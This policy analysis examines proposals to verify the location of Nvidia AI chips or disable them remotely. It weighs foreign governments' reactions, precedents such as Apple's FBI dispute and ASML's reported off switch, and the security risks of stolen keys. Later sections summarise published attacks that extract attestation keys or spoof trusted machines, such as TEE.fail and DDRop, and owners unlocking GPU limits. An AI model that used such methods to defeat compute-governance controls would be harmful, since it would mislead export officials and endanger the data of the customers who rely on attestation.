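Apple's closest equivalent was its 2021 plan to have iPhones check photos for known images of child abuse. Each company designed a limited check itself, perhaps hoping to avoid a broader one. Apple dropped its plan after customers and civil society groups protested. Nvidia is less likely to face that kind of pressure, because a report that a data centre is in Singapore exposes much less than a search of someone's photos. An honest cloud company may welcome a record that helps it pass an audit.

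The two companies' commercial interests also differ. Apple could expect some customers to reward it for refusing, and it did not need the FBI's permission to sell phones. Nvidia still wants to sell chips in China, and Huang told Senator Katie Britt that American companies should be able to sell older generations there if the government allowed it. Accepting location checks may help Nvidia protect its sales, because a company that can show where its chips are has a better chance of persuading officials to let it export more of them. A kill switch would help less with export approval and would frighten buyers far more, so Nvidia will probably keep resisting one.

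With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia also moves away from Apple's strategy of having nothing to hand over. Apple has spent years reducing the customer data it can read, while Nvidia will collect location estimates on its own servers from companies that cannot opt out. An American investigator could demand those records, much as the FBI obtained Farook's iCloud backups, without asking Nvidia to write new software.

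## Would other governments demand the same power over chips, and would buyers leave?

If an American investigator can demand Nvidia's location records, investigators in other countries where Nvidia has staff and customers can try to do the same. Apple's political argument rested on a similar fear that other prosecutors and then foreign governments would follow the FBI, that Apple could no longer refuse them, and that some would use the tool for repression. These four premises apply quite differently to attestation and to disablement.

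### Governments that want to know where chips are

Some foreign governments already want to know where AI chips go. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship American AI chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Signed reports of the chips' locations would have helped both governments enforce their own laws, and Nvidia could have supplied them without weakening any chip. The main loss would be commercial secrecy, since a government could learn how many chips its own companies' foreign competitors had installed. Apple's prediction that other governments will ask for the same power is therefore probably right for attestation, but much less alarming than it was for iPhones.

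The premise about repression is weak too. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that a check based on reply times can confirm which country a chip is in without sending any other data. A phone goes wherever its owner goes, while an AI chip sits in a large building that uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. The Chip Security Act is limited to data-centre chips, so it would not apply to a journalist's laptop. Reports on how chips are used would be more dangerous, because a government could put pressure on a cloud company's customers if it knew what they were computing.

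Nvidia cannot tell a foreign government that it has no tool for locating chips, but it can refuse a demand for their locations on a ground that Apple lacked in 2016. Its sales of advanced chips to many countries need an American licence, and it can say that it reports to the government that issued the licence. That distinction is clear in law, though a large importing country could make similar reports a condition of its own import permits. Most governments would not need to do this, because they can send inspectors to the data centres on their own territory.

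### A switch under one country's law

A power to disable chips would give foreign governments reason to worry even before they asked for any such power themselves. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Nayara had broken no Indian law. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Nayara could have found another email provider fairly quickly. A company whose AI chips stopped working might wait months for replacements, and switching to another American chipmaker would not help if the same law covered them all.

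A chip that Washington could disable would therefore threaten every foreign buyer, including those who never intended to break American rules. Those rules also change. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, recounts that the Trump administration reversed itself on the H20 within months, then approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China in December 2025. A buyer who accepted an off switch would also have to accept later administrations' decisions about when to use it. American agencies might want to use it to enforce sanctions or gain an advantage in a trade dispute, much as other prosecutors wanted to use Apple's program to investigate ordinary crimes.

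Some governments would demand chips without the switch. Lithuania passed a law in 2024 that bars Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could in theory stop its electric buses through the connection it used for software updates. Ruter kept the buses running but announced stricter security requirements for future purchases. Both Lithuania and Ruter thought the ability was reason enough to act, even without evidence that a Chinese company planned to use it. China's regulator went further when it summoned Nvidia in 2025, because it was responding partly to American proposals.

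Other governments might demand some control over the switch, such as a rule that no chip on their territory could be stopped without their signature, but few have the leverage to get it. China has a large market and dominates rare-earth refining, while Nvidia depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. As an example of China's leverage, Feith says the administration extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

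Apple's argument is also weaker for AI chips because fewer governments and companies are involved. Apple feared demands from any country where people used iPhones. But only a handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and a fairly small group of cloud companies and states buys most of them. The governments involved could negotiate a common rule on disabling chips, which would have been hopeless for unlocking phones.

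A switch also wouldn't add much to repression at home. A government that wants to silence a critic's website can already order internet providers to block it, and Access Now, a digital rights group, counted nearly 300 internet shutdowns around the world in 2024. The new power would be over data centres in other countries, so the main risk with chips is that one state would use the switch to pressure another, rather than the repression Apple feared.

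### The Anthropic ruling

An American court recently accepted a version of the foreign buyer's worry in a case between an American vendor and its own government. The Department of War had contracts with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to relax terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the department excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

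Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Congress wrote the law against hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had backed Anthropic, says the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without bad intent. The majority therefore considered what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors".

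The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. Any buyer of a chip with a remote switch could make the same argument. The Pentagon could use it to refuse chips that Nvidia could stop, and a foreign defence ministry would have at least as good a reason to refuse chips that Washington could stop. Location checks would not raise the same concern, because they give the vendor no influence over what the chip does.

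The ruling offers foreign governments limited support because it interprets one American procurement law, and the judges deferred heavily to the department on national security. The dispute also involved a vendor that had openly refused certain uses, while Nvidia places no comparable limits on what its customers compute. In August a California judge had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under another law. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim" and held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

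### What China did about Nvidia's chips

China is the best test of whether buyers leave because they fear their chips could be tracked or disabled, since its government raised that concern publicly and then had to decide which chips to let in. Much of what it did is known only from press reports.

| Date | Product | Reported Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | H20 | Officials advised companies against buying it, especially for government work |
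| September 2025 | RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip made for China | The internet regulator told large companies to stop testing and ordering it |
| October 2025 | Nvidia AI chips | Customs officers stepped up checks at major ports |
| November 2025 | All foreign AI chips | Officials told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips |
| January 2026 | H200 | Customs officials told agents that the chip was not permitted |
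| July and August 2026 | H200 | Officials allowed limited purchases, and the first large deliveries arrived |

The August 2025 advice came soon after China's summons over alleged backdoors in the H20, but it also had another cause. In July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that America wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that it prompted officials to discourage purchases. In this case they objected to dependence on American chips, whether or not the chips had a tracking function.

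The H200 provides further evidence of this. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July 2026 Washington had extended licences to more Chinese buyers, but deliveries remained negligible. That month Beijing began to relent. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

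By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use American chips only for training models and to prefer Chinese ones for running them.

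These limits look much more like industrial policy than fear of a kill switch. The H20 and H200 belong to the same generation of Nvidia designs, so a hidden function in one would be a reason to suspect the other. If Beijing believed Nvidia could shut the chips down, it would be taking a great risk by letting China's leading companies train their models on them. The advice against government use fits a real security concern, and Beijing may well have had both motives. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before anyone in Congress proposed tracking chips.

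Chinese companies showed little sign of leaving, and wanted more of Nvidia's products than the American and Chinese governments would let them have. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with export rules.

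A real switch would probably change this, though nobody has tested it. It would give Beijing the evidence its accusation lacks and Chinese companies their own reason to prefer Huawei. The evidence so far covers only proposals for tracking, which had at most a small effect on sales compared with American export controls and China's wish for self-reliance.

### Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

For years, European officials have mostly complained about getting too little American technology or about losing cloud services. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let ten EU countries buy AI chips freely and capped sales to the other seventeen. Two European commissioners objected that letting the EU buy American chips without limits was an opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took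 effect. In a joint trade statement that August, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with America's to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

Europe's largest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so European governments have good reason to care whether someone in Washington could disable them. A dispute about software shows how those governments might respond. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied having cut off its services to the court, but later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. The court could switch because an alternative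 existed, whereas no European company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

Gulf states have accepted American conditions in return for access. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had spent much of the previous two years trying to get more American chips. Nobody had asked them to accept chips that could be disabled, so their willingness to report is weak evidence of whether they would.

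The loudest recent reaction in Southeast Asia was to export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American licences, The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported. Singapore's government said it took its reputation seriously and did not condone companies using their Singapore links to get around other countries' laws. It was also reviewing the details with American officials, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) warned that the curbs could damage reputations and dampen the region's AI plans.

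None of these statements is about location checks. There is little public sign that any government except China's has objected to the checks, although most may have been waiting to see whether Congress would pass the bill.

### Intel's serial number

The closest precedent for a backlash against an identifiable chip began on 20 January 1999, when Intel announced that its new Pentium III processor would carry a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Online shops could use the number to recognise a customer's computer, and companies could use it to track their own machines. Privacy groups saw that websites and advertisers might also use it to follow people around the internet.

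Five days later the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, a company that sold privacy tools, called for a boycott and parodied Intel's slogan as "Big Brother Inside". Within hours Intel said it would supply software that switched the number off by default. In February the German computer magazine *c't* reported that a program could switch it back on without the owner's knowledge. Some computer makers then disabled the number in their machines' firmware, which was harder to undo.

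The objections soon became political. A November 1999 report for the European Parliament recommended that its committees consider legal measures to keep such chips out of Europeans' computers. In April 2000, Intel confirmed that its next generation of processors would not have the number. Intel's revenue grew about 12 percent in 1999, so the boycott had no visible effect on sales. Intel dropped the feature mainly because it caused trouble and few customers used it.

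Intel's experience supports Apple's claim that customers care about such features, but it is a weak guide to how buyers of AI chips would react. Pentium IIIs went into homes, and their serial numbers could link a person's visits to different websites. People in 1999 objected more to strangers being able to read the number than to the chip having one. Today's data-centre chips have a more powerful identifier, because they sign their replies. Intel's number was unsigned, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out at the time that software could report a false one. Yet Nvidia sells attestation without any boycott, because its customers are companies that want to check their own equipment.

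Intel was also free to drop the serial number, but a chipmaker whose export licence required attestation could not remove that feature just because customers objected.

### Machines that their maker can reportedly switch off

The nearest precedent for disabling chips involves the machines that make them. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, could remotely disable TSMC's most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. These machines print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost more than €200 million each. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that American officials had raised the risk of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down. Two years earlier TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had told CNN that an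 invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable", though the main reason he gave was their dependence on foreign supplies and cooperation.

Buyers did not leave in any visible number. ASML's total sales rose from about €28 billion in 2024 to about €33 billion in 2025, and there is no public report that a chipmaker cancelled an order because of the alleged switch. No other company sells EUV machines, so buyers had no alternative. TSMC also had little reason to fear a measure meant to keep an invader from using its factories.

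The switch also gave ASML limited new power, because EUV machines need frequent servicing and spare parts, and ASML could already halt a machine by withholding them. An AI chip can run for years without help from its maker, so a remote switch would change the relationship between seller and buyer much more.

China is trying to build its own EUV machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype. But this effort is a response to export controls, because the Dutch government had never allowed ASML to sell such machines to China. The ASML case suggests buyers will tolerate an off switch when there is no other supplier and they broadly trust whoever controls it. Many of Nvidia's foreign customers have no other supplier but lack that trust.

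### Could a chipmaker afford to refuse?

Apple was in a strong position to refuse the FBI because it had millions of small customers, some of them grateful for the refusal, and could keep selling phones without the FBI's permission. It could also take its case to a judge. Nvidia's position is weaker in nearly all of these respects.

Nvidia's sales are far more concentrated than Apple's. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue, although some direct customers are computer makers that buy on behalf of others. The largest final buyers are American cloud companies, which would lose little from the Chip Security Act if Commerce accepted their declarations for chips abroad. They therefore have no strong reason to reward Nvidia for resisting location checks. But a cloud company whose whole business depended on Nvidia's chips would have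 reason to object if someone else could disable them, and it would be large enough to be heard.

Licensing makes resistance even harder, because a chipmaker that refused a licence condition would not be allowed to ship. The November rule added five countries to those where an American official must approve a sale, and the Commerce Department can delay an application without winning a court case.

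Foreign buyers have few alternatives. Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. Even if Huawei exported all its chips, it could replace at most about 2 percent of the American supply, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. AMD and the American companies that design their own AI chips would be subject to the same law as Nvidia. Buyers are therefore very unlikely to leave en masse over tracking in the next few years.

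The risk is harder to judge over a longer period. Feith, who favours strict controls, denies that they drive China to develop its own chips, pointing out that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without comparable American restrictions. His argument is fair for China, whose government had decided on self-reliance anyway, but it applies less well to Europe or India, which might start buying worse chips if the better ones came with a foreign off switch. American network equipment makers have had some experience of this. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Cisco reported that its orders had fallen by 18 percent in China and 25 percent in Brazil. Its executives blamed the revelations for part of the drop in China, although demand in developing countries was weak generally.

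### Would tracking win sales?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act think location checks would help American chipmakers sell more. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that export officials must now either refuse many sales, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve them and accept that some chips will end up with smugglers. If officials could check where the chips were, they could safely approve more sales.

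The Megaspeed case makes the argument more credible. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers even after Nvidia stopped selling to it (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). With location checks, an official deciding on a licence could rely less on judging the first buyer.

The argument fails for China because American permission is no longer the main obstacle there, and easier licences cannot increase sales of chips that Beijing will not let in. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department licensed that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the records listed them as "Approved, not shipped". Even if ten Chinese companies had each received 10,000 chips by November, the total would have been only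 about a ninth of the number licensed.

The argument is stronger for Malaysia, the Gulf states and the other countries where buyers are waiting for American approval. But the June text does not require the department to approve sales of chips whose location can be verified. The original bill called only for recommendations on how to make the controls more flexible. Location checks would also not reassure officials who worry about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. A chipmaker would therefore face a definite cost for a benefit that is likely but not guaranteed. Congress could improve these terms by requiring faster decisions for buyers whose chips pass regular checks.

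### When several governments are meant to hold the keys

Apple treated each additional government's demand as a further harm. But if the United States and China agreed to limit large AI training runs, both would need information from the same chips. The system would therefore be meant to serve several governments, and the difficulty would be deciding who holds the keys.

Demands from several governments are manageable for attestation, because two governments can verify the same signed reply without sharing a secret, and each can run its own landmark servers. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, already share some cameras and seals at European nuclear plants, and each draws its own conclusions.

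Disablement needs a rule about how many governments must agree. Suppose a chip needs a new licence every month, and at least *k* of *n* governments must sign it. The chip stops only if so many refuse that fewer than *k* are left:

refusals needed to stop the chip = *n* − *k* + 1

With two governments, no value of *k* (the number of signatures required) works well. If both must sign, either can stop the other's data centres. If one signature is enough, each can keep its own chips running while it breaks the agreement. Adding a third signer that both trust, and requiring two signatures, solves this in theory. Neither government could then stop the other's chips alone, or keep its own running if the third signer judged that it had cheated. With five signers and three signatures required, three would have to refuse to stop a country's chips. But China would be very unlikely to accept that rule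 if the other four signers were the United States and its allies, so who the signers are would matter more than how many must sign.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has a signing key that no single person can use. Since 2010 it has held regular ceremonies to sign the keys that protect the internet's central address directory. At least three of seven volunteers from different countries must attend with physical keys to safe deposit boxes, which hold the cards needed to activate the signing equipment. The arrangement has lasted through many disputes over who should govern the internet. However, both signing sites are in the United States, and a government that feared losing its data centres would probably want more protection than this arrangement offers.

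Sharing the licence key would also achieve little if Nvidia alone could still sign the chip's firmware, because the United States could order Nvidia to write an update that bypassed the other governments' signatures. Each update would therefore need several signatures too, and every government would want time to inspect the code before signing, even when the update fixed an urgent flaw. The governments would also have to trust the factory that made the chips, which for the most advanced designs is usually TSMC's.

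## Would attestation or disablement give attackers a target?

Apple argued in 2016 that attackers would go after any tool it kept, and that a theft would do more harm than the tool did good. AI chips already rely on secret keys for their firmware and for attestation, so how well Apple's argument applies to them depends on what a thief could do with a new key that the existing ones don't allow. If several governments hold keys to the same chips, thieves have more places to try to steal one.

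### What a thief could do with each key

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | Do Nvidia's AI chips use such a key today? |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation key inside one chip | Make another computer answer in that chip's name | Yes |
| The maker's key for certifying chips | Make fake chips pass as genuine | Yes |
| A key for signing shutdown commands | Stop every chip that accepts the commands | No |
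| A key for signing expiring licences | Keep any chip running without permission | No |

A thief with the key for shutdown commands can stop chips from running, while a thief with an attestation key can only make false statements about them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker disables 100,000 GPUs that their owner rents out for $2 an hour each. The owner loses $200,000 an hour, or $14.4 million over three days. The harm to customers would be additional, and could be much larger if a hospital or a payment company was running its software on the chips. Forged location reports for the same 100,000 chips would cost an honest owner nothing, but they could seriously mislead export officials.

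Attackers have already used a remote management system to disable a large number of devices. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, they broke into a network run by the American satellite company Viasat. They used a system that Viasat had built for ordinary maintenance to send commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacements, and the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia for the attack.

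*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving signed licences. A thief who stole the licence key could defeat the controls by issuing unlimited licences, but could not use the key to stop chips. An attacker who wanted to stop them could instead try to destroy every copy of the key, which Petrie warns would disable the chips permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although this gives thieves more copies to look for.

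### Apple's case and the chipmakers'

The FBI wanted Apple to weaken the protection of data stored on a phone, whereas attestation doesn't give anyone access to data. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location-checking software would use the same secure channels as Nvidia's existing attestation service. The software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and would have no access to the customer's models or data.

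Nvidia sells attestation as a way to protect data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts data as it travels to and between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation checks succeed. If someone can fake those checks, a hospital might send patient records to a machine that does not protect them. That danger exists without a tracking law, but a law would increase it somewhat, because smugglers would have a new reason to attack attestation and other criminals could reuse their methods against the hospital.

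The records from location checks would be a target too. The Salt Typhoon hackers copied American carriers' records of court-ordered surveillance, and a list of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would interest the same kind of intelligence service. The CAIS Action Fund says companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but the June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user. The department could reduce the risk by storing little more than whether each chip passed its last check.

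A critic in Tech Policy Press goes further, arguing that any system for tracking chips would immediately become a security vulnerability, open to spoofing, manipulation and targeted attacks. This is a reasonable objection to adding GPS components or beacons, but it is overstated for signed replies sent over a data centre's existing network. Spoofing those replies would make the checks less useful without harming the chips' owner. The software that sends them could have flaws, as could any other program on the server.

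Disablement is closer than attestation to what the FBI asked of Apple, because the maker would create a power that could be used against whoever has the device. It is more dangerous than the FBI's request in one respect, because someone who stole that power could disable a whole fleet with one command, without holding each device.

Supporters of an off switch could borrow the Justice Department's best answer to Apple, that the company already guarded a more dangerous secret. Nvidia already guards one too, its firmware key. But owners decide when to install firmware, and a careful cloud company tries an update on a few machines first. Owners could not test a shutdown command this way, because it has to work without their agreement. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that customers could not hold back for testing, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows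 computers.

### Thefts and laboratory attacks

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported that the first 20 gigabytes the group leaked included two certificates for signing Windows software. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to block the certificates, but until it did, administrators had to set up their own rules.

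There is no public evidence that the group also took the keys for Nvidia's GPU firmware or attestation. Still, the theft shows that a stolen key can remain useful for as long as other machines accept it. Microsoft could update Windows to reject the stolen key, but in Petrie's main design the public half of the licence key is part of the chip's circuits, so those chips would accept a stolen key for as long as they work. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage.

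Academic researchers have also defeated attestation on current server processors. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack named TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the team had extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers could then run AI work on Nvidia GPUs without the usual protections and still pass Nvidia's checks. This worked because Nvidia's system depends on the security of the server's main processor, according to SecurityWeek.

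A newer attack, DDRop, costs less than $200. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the research, which KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published in September. An attacker who controls a server's software and has brief physical access to it can make a machine pass as trusted when it is not.

According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), another team, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, found a weakness in the protocol that connects customers to attested machines. A customer could verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the verification to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected a system that Meta runs for WhatsApp. Location checks based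 on reply time are less exposed to such diversion, because relaying a message takes extra time.

A recommended defence can also fail. Nvidia had advised customers to use error correction against a known memory flaw in its GPUs, but Amir (2026) reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that a new attack had overcome this defence on workstation cards.

The processor makers do not promise to stop attackers who have physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD says it plans no mitigations for a different attack because that attack is outside its published threat model. This limit is defensible for a product meant mainly to protect customers from hackers and from a cloud company's software, but it is less reassuring for customers who worry about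 people inside the building. KU Leuven (2025) noted that maintenance staff or a government could get the access needed for one of these attacks and leave no trace.

These findings are a strong reason not to treat a valid signature as proof when the person holding the machine wants to deceive. They do not prove that location checks fail, because TEE.fail took its keys from server processors, and in a location check the GPU would sign the reply with its own key. There was also no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory.

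### When the owner is the attacker

Apple mainly worried that outsiders might steal its program and use it against iPhone owners. With export controls, the attacker may be the chip's owner. A smuggler can keep a chip in a laboratory for months, with no physical security to protect it. The physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude therefore matter most to export officials.

Owners have already removed limits that Nvidia put on its products. In November 2026, an engineer known as Kate unlocked 80 gigabytes of memory on a discontinued card that Nvidia had sold for cryptocurrency mining with only 8 gigabytes available. The modification cost $8, according to *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026). Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, reports that the full memory worked on nine of the ten cards examined and that the engineer also activated extra processing units. The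 Lapsus$ thieves also wanted a limit removed, and threatened to leak more files unless Nvidia released firmware that lifted its restriction on mining with a series of gaming cards, according to the security firm Venafi.

Nvidia probably meant these limits to separate one kind of customer from another, not to resist a well-funded laboratory, so it could make an off switch much stronger. But smugglers would also have more to gain from breaking it. An H200 is worth roughly $100,000 on the unofficial Chinese market, so a smuggler could spend several thousand dollars per chip defeating the controls and still profit.

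Attestation is hard for smugglers to defeat mainly because every chip has its own key. A smuggler who extracted one key could hide one chip, and would have to repeat the work 10,000 times to hide 10,000. A flaw that exposed every chip's key, or theft of the maker's certifying key, would remove that obstacle.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key, so a smuggler would have no key to extract. The method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but it would have to work on many thousands of ageing chips before officials could rely on it.

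Petrie's off switch also aims to make attackers repeat their work. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential part of the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie designed it mainly to resist a secret project with a $1 billion budget for unlocking at least 10,000 chips. That comes to about $100,000 a chip, which is close to the unofficial price of an H200, so unlocking a chip would have to cost about that much to make smuggling unprofitable.

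Nobody has shown that attestation or disablement would give attackers a target. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and judged that software location checks needed only engineering work, while off switches still needed research. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

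Ansari also argues that such hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals are, because nobody can make tampering impossible. That is a sensible standard for attestation, since an inspector who finds signs of tampering can investigate. It would do little for disablement, because inspectors are unlikely to see a smuggled chip, and by the time they did, the off switch would already have failed.

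### Safeguards and their cost in reliability

Requiring several signatures is the most direct protection against key theft. If a shutdown command needs signatures from any three of five key holders, and each holder has an independent 1 percent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance of a thief getting at least three keys that year is about 1 in 100,000. But if all five holders use the same signing software, a single flaw could expose every key, and the extra signatures would then add no protection.

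If too few holders are available to sign, a chip that stops only on a signed command keeps running, while a chip that needs a renewed licence eventually stops. If each holder is unavailable 1 percent of the time, requiring all five signatures would fail about 5 percent of the time, while requiring any three would fail about once in 100,000 attempts. Ansari found no prototype that uses several parties' signatures to control training runs, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question.

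Expiring licences remove the need to send a shutdown command to a data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that licences could renew automatically in normal times and that governments could refuse renewal in a crisis. It also identifies forged licences as an important risk. Petrie suggests licences lasting several days, which would give engineers time to restore a lost connection.

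However, in Petrie's design a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A data centre recovering from a blackout would need new licences before its chips could work, even if the old ones had not run out. A storm that cut both power and communications could therefore keep honest owners' chips idle after the power came back.

The number of licences is also a problem. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, and two licences per block each day. That is 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. A designer might reduce this by signing licences in batches, but the system would still have to sign them automatically and continuously, so its operators could not lock the key in a vault and gather witnesses each time they used it. Licences that lasted longer would allow more careful signing but would also help smugglers.

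A softer penalty would only slightly limit the damage from mistakes. Ansari describes a proposal under which a chip with an expired licence would run at 1 percent of normal performance. Engineers could still communicate with and test the chip, but for most customers the service would effectively be down.

Rate limits would give owners time to react. If a system could stop only 1 percent of the 100,000 rented GPUs each day, a thief who went unnoticed for three days would stop 3,000 of them. The lost rent would be $288,000 instead of $14.4 million. The harm could be greater if the GPUs were working together on one training run, because losing a few can interrupt the rest. But under the same limit, officials would need 100 days to stop 100,000 smuggled chips.

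The limit must also hold against someone who has the key. Each chip receives only its own command, so it cannot count how many others have stopped, and a thief could bypass a limit enforced only on the maker's server. It would be safer for each chip to warn its owner and wait, perhaps for 72 hours, before shutting down. That would give an honest owner time to appeal, but it would also let a smuggler finish a job or try to defeat the switch. The delay would also make the system of little use in an emergency.

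Open designs would help outsiders find mistakes before attackers do. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study of Nvidia's confidential computing system, found it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and concluded that the complexity gives attackers more places to look for flaws. Ansari reports that some designers recommend open-source security components such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and Nvidia helped found the Caliptra project. Publishing a design has little effect on everyday reliability, but if researchers later find a flaw in a fixed circuit, attackers learn of it and the maker cannot repair it. Buyers would also need evidence that the factory had built the published design. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

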